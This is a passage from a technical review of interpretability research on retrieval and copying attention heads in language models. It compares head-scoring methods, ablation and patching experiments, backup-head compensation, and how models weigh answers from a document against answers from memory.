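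In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 32 query-focused heads included only 8 of the top 32 heads by the older score. The two top-64 lists shared 32 heads. Random lists would share about one head in a top 32 and four in a top 64, so the tests clearly detect something related, but most of their top 32 heads differ. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the 32 heads from the older list did much less harm, even though that list came from the needle test itself.

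The new method changed both the scoring rule and the data. To separate their effects, Zhang and colleagues used each set of heads to rank passages from the chat histories by the attention they received, and measured how much of the relevant material each set retrieved.

| Heads used for the search | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| All heads | 73.2% | 67.1% |
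| Retrieval score, needle data | 81.5% | 70.7% |
| Query-focused score, needle data | 83.4% | 79.7% |
| Query-focused score, chat-history questions | 85.6% | 83.2% |

Both changes helped, and in Qwen2.5-7B most of the gain came from the scoring rule.

This score mostly measures attention from question tokens, but the model predicts the answer at later positions. A head's output at a question token is added to that token's residual stream, so it can affect the answer only if heads in later layers carry it forward. A query-focused head may therefore locate the evidence while another head copies it.

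Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, separated the search from the answer even further by running the document through the model in advance and storing the keys of selected heads. Later they ran the question through the model on its own and compared its queries with the stored keys. They selected heads by how much attention the question would put on the tokens of the answer. When the best 16 heads in Llama-3.1-8B narrowed a text of 128,000 tokens down to 2,048, those tokens contained the answer for 80.9% of questions, compared with 69.3% for BM25, a standard keyword search.

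These 16 heads were token-matching heads, and in Llama and Mistral models they behaved like induction heads. The two best were in layer 2, near the start of the network. Masking the selected heads also made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B much worse at answering from a long text in the ordinary way than masking random heads from the same layers did. This suggests that the induction mechanism still does much of the searching in long-context models. However, 16 is a setting that Ma and colleagues chose, not a count of all such heads.

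### Scoring what a head writes

Neither score distinguishes between two heads that attend to the same place but write different things. In the Yuki example from earlier, an attention score would give a higher rank to the head that attends more to the evidence, even though that head adds nothing to the answer's logit. Gema and colleagues instead use Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), which ranks heads by $\phi_{t,j}$, their direct contribution to the correct token's logit.

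Simply adding up $\phi$ over all positions would reward a head that raises the answer's logit whatever it reads. LOCOS therefore compares the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle has $n$ tokens and the head can read $N$ positions in total, the two quantities are

$$\Phi_t^{+} = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j} \qquad\qquad \Phi_t^{-} = \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}$$

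The fraction in the second formula scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. A head's score is the average of $\Phi_t^{+} - \Phi_t^{-}$ over every correct answer token, using only runs where the model's answer was mostly right.

Gema and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers for a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens. The needle adds 4.7 to Yuki's logit. The other 2,988 positions add 58.3 in total, or 0.23 for every 12 tokens. The difference is about 4.5, so the head counts as a strong retrieval head even though most of its total contribution comes from outside the needle.

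The score can also be negative, either because a head's support for the answer comes mainly from elsewhere in the text or because the head reads the needle and makes the answer less likely. A suppression head could therefore pass the older test but fail this one. The two tests roughly agree for a head that attends to a single token and writes that token.

Tests for copying heads give different results when the model has to connect question and evidence by meaning. Gema and colleagues used NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions share almost no words with the sentence that answers them. One model's best head had a retrieval score of 0.97 on an ordinary needle test, but the best score on NoLiMa was 0.03.

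To check that the heads mattered, the researchers ablated them in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families. They replaced each chosen head's query with an average one, so its attention no longer depended on the text, and left its OV circuit unchanged. They then measured ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the output's wording matches the correct answer, on 800 questions not used to choose the heads. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with all its heads intact.

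| How they ranked Qwen3-8B's heads | ROUGE-L after ablating 50 |
|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| The same contrast, using attention alone | 0.148 |
| Retrieval score, from an ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score, from NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Ablating up to 50 random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads brought the score to nearly zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

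The comparison with the older score is somewhat uneven because LOCOS picked its heads on NoLiMa, while the stronger of the two older lists came from a different task. The second row of the table is a fairer comparison, since it uses the same data and contrast and leaves out only what the head writes. There, LOCOS was clearly better at finding important heads in three models and about equal in two, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

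In the sixth model, Gemma-3-27B, LOCOS identified copying heads less well than attention alone. Ablating the 20 heads that ranked highest on attention lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 LOCOS heads. Gema and colleagues tried correcting the scores with a tuned lens, which partly accounts for what later layers do to a head's output. This closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads, but the heads it ranked highest were less damaging to ablate. Nobody has fully explained why attention alone worked better for this model.

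This kind of test could be circular. If it selects heads because they raise the answer's logit, removing them should lower that logit whether or not they have anything to do with retrieval. To check this, Gema and colleagues also ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which affect the answer's logit strongly but mostly from positions outside the needle, and the NoLiMa results barely changed. Ablating the top-scoring heads left the models' general knowledge and arithmetic close to normal. It lowered scores on the ordinary needle test in five of the six models, though less steeply, so the list also includes heads that help with literal copying.

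Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads also hurt Qwen3-8B on harder tasks. Its accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which asks where an object is after a series of moves. But across the six models and two benchmarks, LOCOS identified the most damaging heads in only six of twelve cases. On MuSiQue, the older retrieval score identified more damaging heads than LOCOS in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. A longer list that combines results from several tests would probably miss fewer heads than a list from any one test.

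As a further check, the researchers scored each head of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B by activation patching. They took one head's output from a run with the needle and inserted it into a run without the needle. The top 10 heads by this measure included only 2 of the LOCOS top 10 for Qwen3-8B and 3 for Gemma-3-12B. Such a mismatch can arise because patching can detect a head whose output becomes the answer only after a later feed-forward layer has processed it, which $\phi$ can't. Patching one head at a time can also underrate heads that do the same job as others. Gema and colleagues conclude that the heads on their list matter as a group, but that individual heads need not be essential.

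The methods each observe a different stage of the process:

| Test | What it observes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue score | The head's weights | What earlier layers add to the text the head reads |
| Retrieval score (Wu and colleagues) | The most-attended token at each step of the answer | What the head writes, and evidence in different words |
| Query-focused score (Zhang and colleagues) | Attention from the question to relevant passages | What the head writes, and whether the answer uses it |
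| LOCOS (Gema and colleagues) | The direct effect of the needle on the answer's logit | Effects that pass through later layers |
| Patching single heads | The change in the answer when one head's output changes | Heads that do the same job as others |

The lists may therefore disagree partly because they identify heads with different functions. The highest-scoring LOCOS heads in the Qwen3 models are all in the last quarter of the network, whereas the best search heads that Ma and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B are near the start. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) describes a similar difference in models that take several images as input, where "pointer" heads select an input and "writer" heads encode the output. It suggests looking for the same difference among text retrieval heads but doesn't do so.

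### How many heads copy at each step

Different tests can find similar numbers of heads without finding the same heads. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used a looser retrieval score that credits a head if the position it attends to most at the start of the answer is anywhere in the needle. With the same threshold of 0.1, this gave 47 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 42 in Llama-2-7B, 59 in Qwen2.5-7B and 87 in OLMo-2-7B. That is about 4% to 9% of each model's heads, not far from the earlier 3% to 6%.

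Bayram ranked the heads again with a stricter score, which follows attention from the answer's tokens. Of the heads on either list, only 22% were on both for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 47% for OLMo-2-7B. The number of copying heads found in OLMo-2-7B also varied between 81 and 95, depending on which text lengths the test included.

These lists all rank heads by their average behaviour. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead asked which heads are copying at each step of an answer. For each generated token, they counted a head as copying if its most-attended token was in the needle and matched the token being generated, the same two conditions used in the original score. The needle was "The magic word is" followed by a long random identifier, so no model could have learned the answer in training.

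| Model | Heads in total | Copying at an average step | Copying at some step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 6.2 | 172 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copy at a typical step, but 238 heads, or 23% of the total, copy at one or more steps. The share is 36% in Qwen3-8B and between 11% and 23% in the other three models. In the older study, 27% to 55% of heads scored above zero. Only Qwen3-8B falls within that range, but the older study used different needles and mostly different models. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than half of the active heads typically stay active from one token to the next.

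Lin and colleagues argue that even a long fixed list misses most of the heads active at a given step. They measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads that two sets share by the number that appear in either. For Llama-3.1-8B, the index between the active heads and a fixed list of the 20 heads that were best on average was 0.35. It fell to 0.12 when they extended the list to 100 heads. They took this drop as evidence that the active heads come from outside the list.

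However, a stable pool of about a hundred heads does most of the copying, with different heads active at different steps, and most of the 238 heads copy only rarely. If 13 heads are active and all 13 are on a list of 100, the index is 13/100, or 0.13, which is the highest value it could reach. The measured value was 0.124, so the list must have contained roughly 95% of the heads active at an average step. The same calculation gives about 90% for Qwen3-8B and 99% for the other three models. Even the list of 20 contained perhaps eight or nine of the 13 active heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

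In a masking experiment, Lin and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B once at each step to see which heads were copying, masked those heads, and had the model generate the token again. This destroyed its accuracy at nearly every text length and needle position. Masking the same average number of heads from the top of the fixed list reduced accuracy much less, as did masking random heads.

When the active heads were gradually masked in a 5,000-token text, accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by the time 20 were masked. Other heads began to copy in their place, including 4.5 to 7 of the top 20 on the fixed list, but couldn't make up for the loss. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, masking the heads attending to the supporting facts at each step again did more harm than masking a fixed list.

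This is good evidence that the heads active at a given step matter at that step. But the comparison favours the active heads, because the experimenters chose them for already attending to the right token. At any step, some heads on a fixed list are idle, and masking those changes nothing. The experiment doesn't show that the two sets perform different functions.

Predicting which heads would be active next, instead of using a fixed set, also made only a modest difference in practice. In a further test on HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues used five heads to select which parts of the context a model could see. One version used a small network trained to predict the heads, and the other used the same five throughout. Llama-3.1-8B answered 45.6% of questions correctly with predicted heads and 39.8% with fixed ones. Llama-3.2-3B did better with fixed heads, at 42.8% compared with 38.4% for predicted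 ones. For the other three models, the difference was less than two percentage points.

### Do different tasks and models use the same heads?

*Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) found that retrieval scores from question answering differed considerably from scores on a task where the model had to cite the right documents in a summary. This suggests that tasks use partly different subsets of heads, so a list of heads from one task may be of limited use for others.

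In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested whether the heads that matter for one task also matter for others. They gave three open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, eight tasks that required extracting a fact from annual reports filed with the US financial regulator. For each task, they ranked the query-focused heads, ablated the top ones, and measured accuracy on all eight tasks. Within a model, ablating the heads found on one task usually lowered accuracy on the others as well. When the researchers restored the original outputs of these heads, the correct answer regained much or nearly all of the log-probability it had lost. Restoring random or low-ranked heads had no such effect.

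These two findings are compatible, because rankings from different tasks can differ in many places and still share the heads that do most of the copying. The eight tasks Anand and colleagues used were also quite similar, since all involved extracting facts from the same kind of document.

The correspondence was much weaker across models. The harm from ablating the heads from a given task in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in harm in another. The tasks that were easiest to break were more consistent across models, with 18% to 59% of the variation in common. Researchers therefore have to make a new list of heads for each model, although tests on one model may give a rough idea of which tasks will suffer in another.

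Some heads do the same job for different kinds of input. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) studied Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both text and images, and compared the heads it uses to transcribe text in pictures with those it uses in a text-only needle test. Between 74% and 85% of the transcription heads were also among its 30 copying heads for text. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports that models use largely the same heads to retrieve a string of digits whether it is spoken in a recording or shown in a video, but a partly different set for a different kind of target. Which heads a model uses seems to depend more on what it has to find than on the form of the evidence.

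### What "non-copying head" can mean

Because the tests disagree, "non-copying" can mean several things. Usually it means that a head scored below a threshold in a particular test. At the usual threshold of 0.1, about 95% of heads are non-copying, but many of them sometimes copy some tokens. By a stricter definition, a non-copying head is one that never copied at all in the experiments of Lin and colleagues, which is true of 786 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Those experiments used only one kind of needle, and a head that doesn't copy random identifiers might still copy names or dates.

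A head can also fail the literal test and still carry evidence. The concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues studied copy a word's meaning, which counts as copying under the broad definition. Some of the heads that LOCOS ranks highly write the answer while attending to different words. These are harder to classify, because raising the logit of "Yuki" while attending to a landmark isn't quite copying the landmark's meaning either, but it would still be wrong to treat them as idle.

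The reason a head scored low matters most to anyone who hopes to make more heads carry evidence. Its OV circuit may be able to copy, but its QK circuit directed its attention elsewhere in the test. Redirecting that attention might make the head carry the evidence. Alternatively, the head may write nothing useful about the evidence even when it attends to it, like the head with 0.30 of its attention on the Eiffel Tower. In that case, more attention wouldn't help, and the head's weights or output would have to change. Both kinds of head can have a retrieval score of zero, so that score can't identify which heads are worth trying to use.

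## What shows that these heads carry information into the answer?

A head can attend to the right name, and even push the model's output towards it, without the answer depending on that head. Ablation and patching can test whether the answer depends on the head. The most detailed experiment of this kind used a small model and a very simple task.

### Name movers in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the task mentioned earlier with copy suppression, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives a drink. If Mary and John go to the store and John gives the drink, the right name is "Mary", which appears only once in the sentence. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name had a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56. As with the museum question, the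 model has to bring the answer from the prompt to the last position, but here it must also choose between two names.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers developed path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output and lets every later component react. Path patching lets the change travel only along chosen routes. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they did the following:

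1. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and saved every head's output from both runs.
2. They ran the original sentence again with all heads frozen at their original outputs, except for one head, which got its output from the other version.
3. They let the feed-forward layers recompute and measured how much Mary's lead over John changed.

Because the other heads are frozen, they can't pass the change on or make up for it. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer 9, head 6, and so on, counting from zero) cut Mary's lead sharply. Patching 10.7 or 11.10, the suppression heads described earlier as L10H7 and L11H10, increased it.

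The three helpful heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name on average, and the more they attended to a name, the more they wrote towards it. To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first feed-forward layer and passed it through each head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix. They counted how often the name was among the top five tokens. This rate, called the copy score, was above 95% for all three heads and below 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads name-mover heads.

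Name movers copy whichever name they attend to. Four earlier heads, in layers 7 and 8, change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to the repeated name. When the experimenters patched these four heads with outputs that pointed to the wrong name, the name movers copied "John" instead, and John led by 3.16. This is strong evidence that the name movers carry the answer, because changing what they attend to reversed the answer. Induction heads also take part, but here they supply the position of the first "John" and don't copy a name to the output. A head's score on random repeated tokens is therefore not enough to tell what it does in another task.

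### Why removing one head can be misleading

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names. Mary's lead fell by only 5%, though they had expected the task to fail. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model and found other heads promoting the right name. They selected the eight strongest and called them backup name movers. Four of these behaved much like the originals, and two attended equally to both names and copied both.

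Ablating one head at a time can understate the head's effect if another head compensates for its loss. Suppose head A adds 3 to Okafor's logit, and head B adds nothing while A is working but 2.5 once A is removed. Removing A lowers the logit by 0.5, removing B doesn't change it, and removing both lowers it by 3. Someone who ablated only one head at a time would conclude that A matters a little and B not at all.

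Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the name movers' real effect in GPT-2 small. Removing the name movers lowered the right name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. The name movers therefore contributed at least 0.85 to the lead, and removing them alone revealed only a third of that. Removing both groups reduced the lead by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

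Gong and colleagues used this to search for backups. They measured how much removing each head changed the output, first in the intact model and then with the name movers removed, and ranked heads by how much this effect grew. The ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

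McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads respond to what the name movers write, which explains why they contribute little until the name movers fail. The backups attend less to a name that the name movers have already promoted, and more to it when the name movers are removed. Suppression heads do the reverse. Neither response requires the model to detect damage.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup switching on is opposition that was there all along. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters true and false statements to judge, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then turned that signal down in steps and measured what later components contributed. A component that switches on should contribute a constant amount until the signal gets weak enough. Most components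 instead followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is component $r$'s contribution to the verdict, and $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favours neither verdict, and −1 when the signal is reversed. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the signal more as the signal gets stronger. Of 81 components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

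Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, but found that their contribution grew gradually as more name movers were removed, which also fits the counterweight account. The difference matters for attempts to strengthen copying because, if counterweights oppose copying heads in larger models too, strengthening a copying head would also increase the counterweights' effect against it. This remains a guess, since Ahmad and colleagues didn't test signals stronger than normal.

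Compensation also occurs outside this task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw attention layers compensate for one another in models trained without dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested single heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found partial compensation for many heads in later layers.

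### Masking copying heads in long documents

Removing many heads at once leaves fewer to compensate. Wu and colleagues masked increasing numbers of the top retrieval heads in models with 6 to 34 billion parameters, then tested the models on needles that hadn't been used to find the heads. With 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of all attention heads, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of random heads lowered the score much less.

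Masking only the strongest heads, roughly those with retrieval scores above 0.4, made models omit parts of the answer. Asked for the best thing to do in San Francisco, a model might mention eating a sandwich but leave out Dolores Park. As more heads were masked, models more often invented an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. The sentences stayed fluent, so the masking hadn't simply destroyed the models' ability to write.

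Wu and colleagues also looked at mistakes that models made without any masking. When a model copied the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong place. When it invented an answer, they mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, where heads often attend when nothing else is relevant to them. This second finding is only a correlation, because an earlier layer may have failed to locate the needle and left the retrieval heads with nothing relevant to attend to.

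For a more realistic test, the researchers had GPT-4 write questions about recent news articles that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 could not have seen in training. Masking random heads made no significant difference to the model's answers. Masking retrieval heads lowered F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% and 23.1%. The text doesn't specify how many heads were masked for either figure. Both drops are much smaller than the drop on the needle test, perhaps because heads that the needle test doesn't identify also help with ordinary articles.

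Masking also hurt chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps before answering. On general-knowledge questions (MMLU), multi-step questions (MuSiQue) and grade-school maths (GSM8K), the masked model overlooked facts stated in the question and made up others. When the model answered without writing out steps, masking either kind of head made little difference. Wu and colleagues attribute this to knowledge stored in the feed-forward layers. That is plausible for MMLU but less so for maths problems, which a model can't usually answer from memory. A 7-billion-parameter model may score so low on maths problems without written steps that masking can't lower its score much further.

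Later studies have repeated the basic result with newer models and closer controls.

| Test | Intact model | Copying heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passphrase, OLMo-2-7B, 87 heads | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| RULER at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B, 16 heads | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| RULER at 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, 64 heads | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 |
| Long documents with images | 48.2 | 5.7 | 32.2 |
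| Slide decks | 71.2 | 8.9 | 52.6 |

The first row comes from Bayram, who found the same contrast between copying heads and random heads in a Qwen model. The next two come from Ma and colleagues, who used RULER, a collection of long-context tests, and masked many random sets of heads (the table gives the median). The last two rows come from *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), which masked heads in a model that reads text and pictures. Those heads had been found with artificial needle tests, so masking them also did damage on documents unlike the ones used to find them.

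On the passphrase test, masking random heads had no effect. In the other four rows, it caused about a quarter to almost half as much loss as masking the top heads. Llama-3.1-8B lost 75 points without its 64 top heads and 34 points without 64 random ones. Some of the loss on realistic tasks therefore comes from removing that many heads, whichever they are, and only the rest is evidence about copying.

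Random heads are also an imperfect control when the copying heads cluster in particular layers, so *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) drew its control heads from the same layers. It studied Qwen and Gemma models that reason in writing while they retrieve or count items in a long text. Zeroing the heads that fetch each item made the models worse at producing the next one than zeroing the control heads did. The fetching heads had been chosen on different texts from those used in the test. The link between copying and written reasoning therefore also appears in newer models.

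### Answers from the document and answers from memory

Masking shows that copying heads matter, but it doesn't identify the other components that produce an answer when the model doesn't copy. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for the components behind both kinds of answer in Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3. They had a larger model write a passage about each of a set of factual questions, then made two versions of each passage. In one they replaced the answer with a similar but false one, for example placing the Space Needle in New York, and in the other they replaced it with a dash. The models copied the answer from the first version, but relied on knowledge stored in their weights when given the second.

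For each attention head and feed-forward layer, the experimenters replaced its output with one from a run with an unrelated passage and question. They let the change affect the logits only directly, and measured how much the probability of the original answer fell. They then added components to the set being replaced, starting with the most important, until the answer's probability was close to zero.

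About ten heads, or four or five whole attention layers, were enough for answers from the passage. Answers from memory needed more than 30 heads, and the feed-forward layers mattered more for them in all three models. Llama-3-8B was a partial exception, since its last feed-forward layer also had a large effect on answers copied from the passage.

The circuits for answering from the passage and from memory partly overlap. For each model, Basu and colleagues list 14 heads for answers from the passage. Three of Vicuna's 14 also appear on its list for answers from memory, as do four of Phi-3's and six of Llama-3-8B's. Random lists of the same lengths would share about one head or fewer. Some heads apparently help produce the answer whether it comes from the passage or from memory.

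The passage circuit also mattered on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages. Cutting the circuit's direct connections to the output lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 0.84 to 0.12, while cutting a random circuit lowered it much less. The researchers found nearly the same heads whether they used questions about countries, capitals or languages.

Basu and colleagues also switched most of the models' answers from memory to the passage. In the three most important attention layers of the passage circuit, they multiplied the score for the answer's position by 10 before the softmax. The models then gave the passage's answer to 92% of the questions they had previously answered from memory. Removing the direct effect of the feed-forward layers from the memory circuit did the same for 68%.

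The passage's "answer" in this test was the dash, which makes these figures less impressive. The experiment shows that more attention can force these layers to copy whatever is at a chosen position, even punctuation. It doesn't show that the same change would make a model prefer Okafor to Lindgren. Testing that would require a passage with a believable rival answer. The experimenters also had to know in advance where the answer was.

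Basu and colleagues used a single head from the passage circuit to trace answers to their source. As the model generated each token, they recorded which stretch of text this head attended to most, and took that stretch as the source. On several benchmarks, this matched the true source more often than asking the model to cite its evidence did. It worked less well when the answer combined several facts, and its F1 was only 0.14 for yes-or-no answers. Adding the stretch to the prompt as a hint improved the models' accuracy by up to 9%.

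The head attended to the answer's position in the document even when the model answered from memory. So a head can attend to the right place even when the answer doesn't come from there.

### Cutting one path at a time

Masking a whole head removes everything it writes, including what it took from other tokens. More precise methods remove only what it took from one token, which is one term in the sum that makes up the head's output. Suppose that a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Okafor" and 0.2 on other tokens. An experimenter who wants to know what the name contributes could do any of these:

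- Zero the head's output. This removes the name's term along with all the others.
- Block attention to the name before the softmax. This removes the name's term, but the remaining weights must still add up to one, so each grows fivefold. The head now writes much more about the other tokens, and that alone could spoil the answer.
- Remove the name's term after the softmax. The other terms keep their original sizes, so any immediate change is due to the missing name.

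The last option follows value zeroing, which deletes a token's value vector but keeps its key and query. Some of the masking studies instead disturb a head's query. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* notes that a head with a disturbed query still writes something, but from the wrong positions.

All these methods remove information. Cross-prompt patching, a form of activation patching, adds it by moving an internal state from a prompt that contains a name into one that doesn't. This can test whether that state is enough to supply the name. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both removal and patching to find which layers copy a name in Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Their prompts stated a fact such as "Einstein is my friend" and then asked for the friend's name.

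To test a block of layers, they used a second prompt with a filler word in place of the name and worked in three steps:

1. They ran the prompt with "Einstein" up to the start of the block and saved the state at the name's position.
2. They inserted this state at the same position in the filler prompt, ran the model to the end of the block, and saved the state at the last position.
3. They inserted that second state into a fresh run of the filler prompt at the same layer and let the model answer.

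Other tokens couldn't attend to the name, so it could reach the answer only if the last position read it within the block of layers being tested. Blocks in the second half of the network produced correct answers, while none in the first half did, and the best 12-layer blocks succeeded almost every time. Two groups of layers contributed most, one around layer 20 and one near the end, while the layers around 24 contributed less. When attention to the name was instead removed from eight layers at a time, the model failed most often when the removal affected one of these same two groups.

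So these late layers are necessary for copying a name and, in this set-up, sufficient. But He and colleagues counted any correct name for the person as a success, used only single-token names, and left out prompts where blocking the other tokens' attention led to a wrong name. Each layer also has 32 heads, and the experiment doesn't show which of them copied the name.

The excluded prompts raise the question of why it matters whether other tokens attend to the name. A second experiment let the last position attend to every token but stopped the words around the name from attending to the name. Almost half of the time, the model identified the right person but changed the name, for example answering "George" for Orwell. Feucht and colleagues found a similar split between copying a meaning and copying exact tokens. For two of the five prompt types, the model often gave a completely wrong answer,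 such as "Mouse" for Nobel in a list of objects.

In those two cases, the late layers were attending less to the name. When the experimenters restored that attention, almost every answer referred to the right person again. Letting the surrounding words attend to the name in just two layers also helped a great deal, and layers 5 and 6 worked best. Early layers therefore help the late ones find the name, even though they don't carry it into the answer themselves.

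The surrounding words don't usually store the name. When the last position could attend to them but not to the name itself, nearly every answer was wrong. The model recovered some names when an accurate and fairly specific description followed them, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", although that phrase fits many people. Another person's profession didn't help, and neither did "a human". For the museum prompt, this suggests that a late head copies "Okafor" from the name's own position, but that the words "appointed" and "as director" help the head attend there. He and colleagues tested only one model, on very short prompts.

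### What a group's importance says about its members

Together, the masking experiments are good evidence that groups of copying heads are necessary for answering from a document. This applies both to the heads that Lin and colleagues found active at each step of an answer and to the heads that LOCOS ranks highly. It is harder to show that such a group is sufficient. Wang and colleagues tried in GPT-2 small by keeping 26 heads and replacing the outputs of the rest with averages, which preserved 87% of the correct name's lead. They left the feed-forward layers in place, and removing all but the first made the task impossible.

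The researchers also checked whether their 26 heads responded to damage as the full model did. The two agreed when the damage was chosen at random, but they differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead, when it was chosen to expose a difference. The circuit therefore lacked something that the full model could use. None of the long-document masking studies ran the reverse test of keeping the copying heads and removing the other 95% of heads.

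These experiments also don't isolate a separate role for each head. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B reason about invented creatures and looked for the heads that write each answer. They didn't switch any heads off, because they expected backup heads to confuse the result. Several heads, all in the 16th layer or later, wrote the same answer at once. They took it from the worked examples in the prompt, the question, or the reasoning the model had already written. Even the roles that Feucht and colleagues separated overlap in some models. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the concept heads also damaged the copying of nonsense tokens.

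Almost all of this evidence comes from taking copying away, which is its largest gap for anyone hoping to improve faithfulness. A group of heads can be necessary without being what limits a model's accuracy. If the copying heads already carry "Okafor" strongly and the model still answers "Lindgren", something else is deciding the answer, and more copying may not help.

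## What happens to copying when a model ignores correct context?

A common account of unfaithful answers is that attention heads bring in the document's answer, feed-forward layers add the remembered one, and the model outputs the answer with the stronger signal. On the museum prompt, the heads push the output towards Okafor and the feed-forward layers push it towards Lindgren.

The residual stream makes this easy to write down. Let $u_O$ and $u_L$ be the unembedding rows for Okafor and Lindgren, $a_h$ the output of head $h$ at the last position, and $f_\ell$ the output of the feed-forward layer in layer $\ell$. Leaving out normalisation and the last token's own embedding, Okafor's lead over Lindgren is

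$$\Delta = \sum_h (u_O - u_L)^{\top} a_h + \sum_\ell (u_O - u_L)^{\top} f_\ell$$

With some invented numbers, the contest could go like this:

| Heads add | Feed-forward layers add | Okafor's lead | Okafor's share of the two names' probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −3 | +1 | 73% |
| +2.5 | −3 | −0.5 | 38% |
| +4 | −4.5 | −0.5 | 38% |

The model answers Lindgren in both of the lower rows, in one because copying is weak and in the other because memory is strong. The answer alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

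The equation holds for any answer because it only adds up what the network wrote, but the claim that heads supply the document's answer and feed-forward layers supply the remembered one needs evidence. The two sums also affect each other. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) traced facts through Llama-2 and Phi-2 and found that when the prompt included a relevant passage, less information reached the last position from the subject of the question, and the answer came from the passage instead. So a document can weaken the remembered signal as well as compete with it.

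### Two scores for two sources

*ReDeEP* tests the account on realistic RAG output, using Llama-2-7B-chat and RAGTruth, a collection of answers, news summaries and texts written from data in which human annotators had marked statements that the source didn't support. It compares truthful and hallucinated responses in cases where the retrieved text was accurate and relevant. A hallucinated response here may contain a remembered answer, like Lindgren, or a detail that the model made up.

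The External Context Score is meant to measure how well a head's reading of the document carries through to the response. For each generated token $n$ and each head $h$, the researchers took the 10% of document tokens that the head attended to most. Call this set $I$. They averaged the final-layer states of those tokens and compared the average with the final-layer state at $n$:

$$E_n^{h} = \cos\left(\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} x_j^{L},\; x_n^{L}\right)$$

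Here $x^{L}$ is the residual stream after the last layer, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A head's score for a response is the average of its scores over the response's tokens.

The Parametric Knowledge Score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction. The researchers applied the logit lens just before and just after the layer, which gives two probability distributions over the vocabulary, and measured the distance between them:

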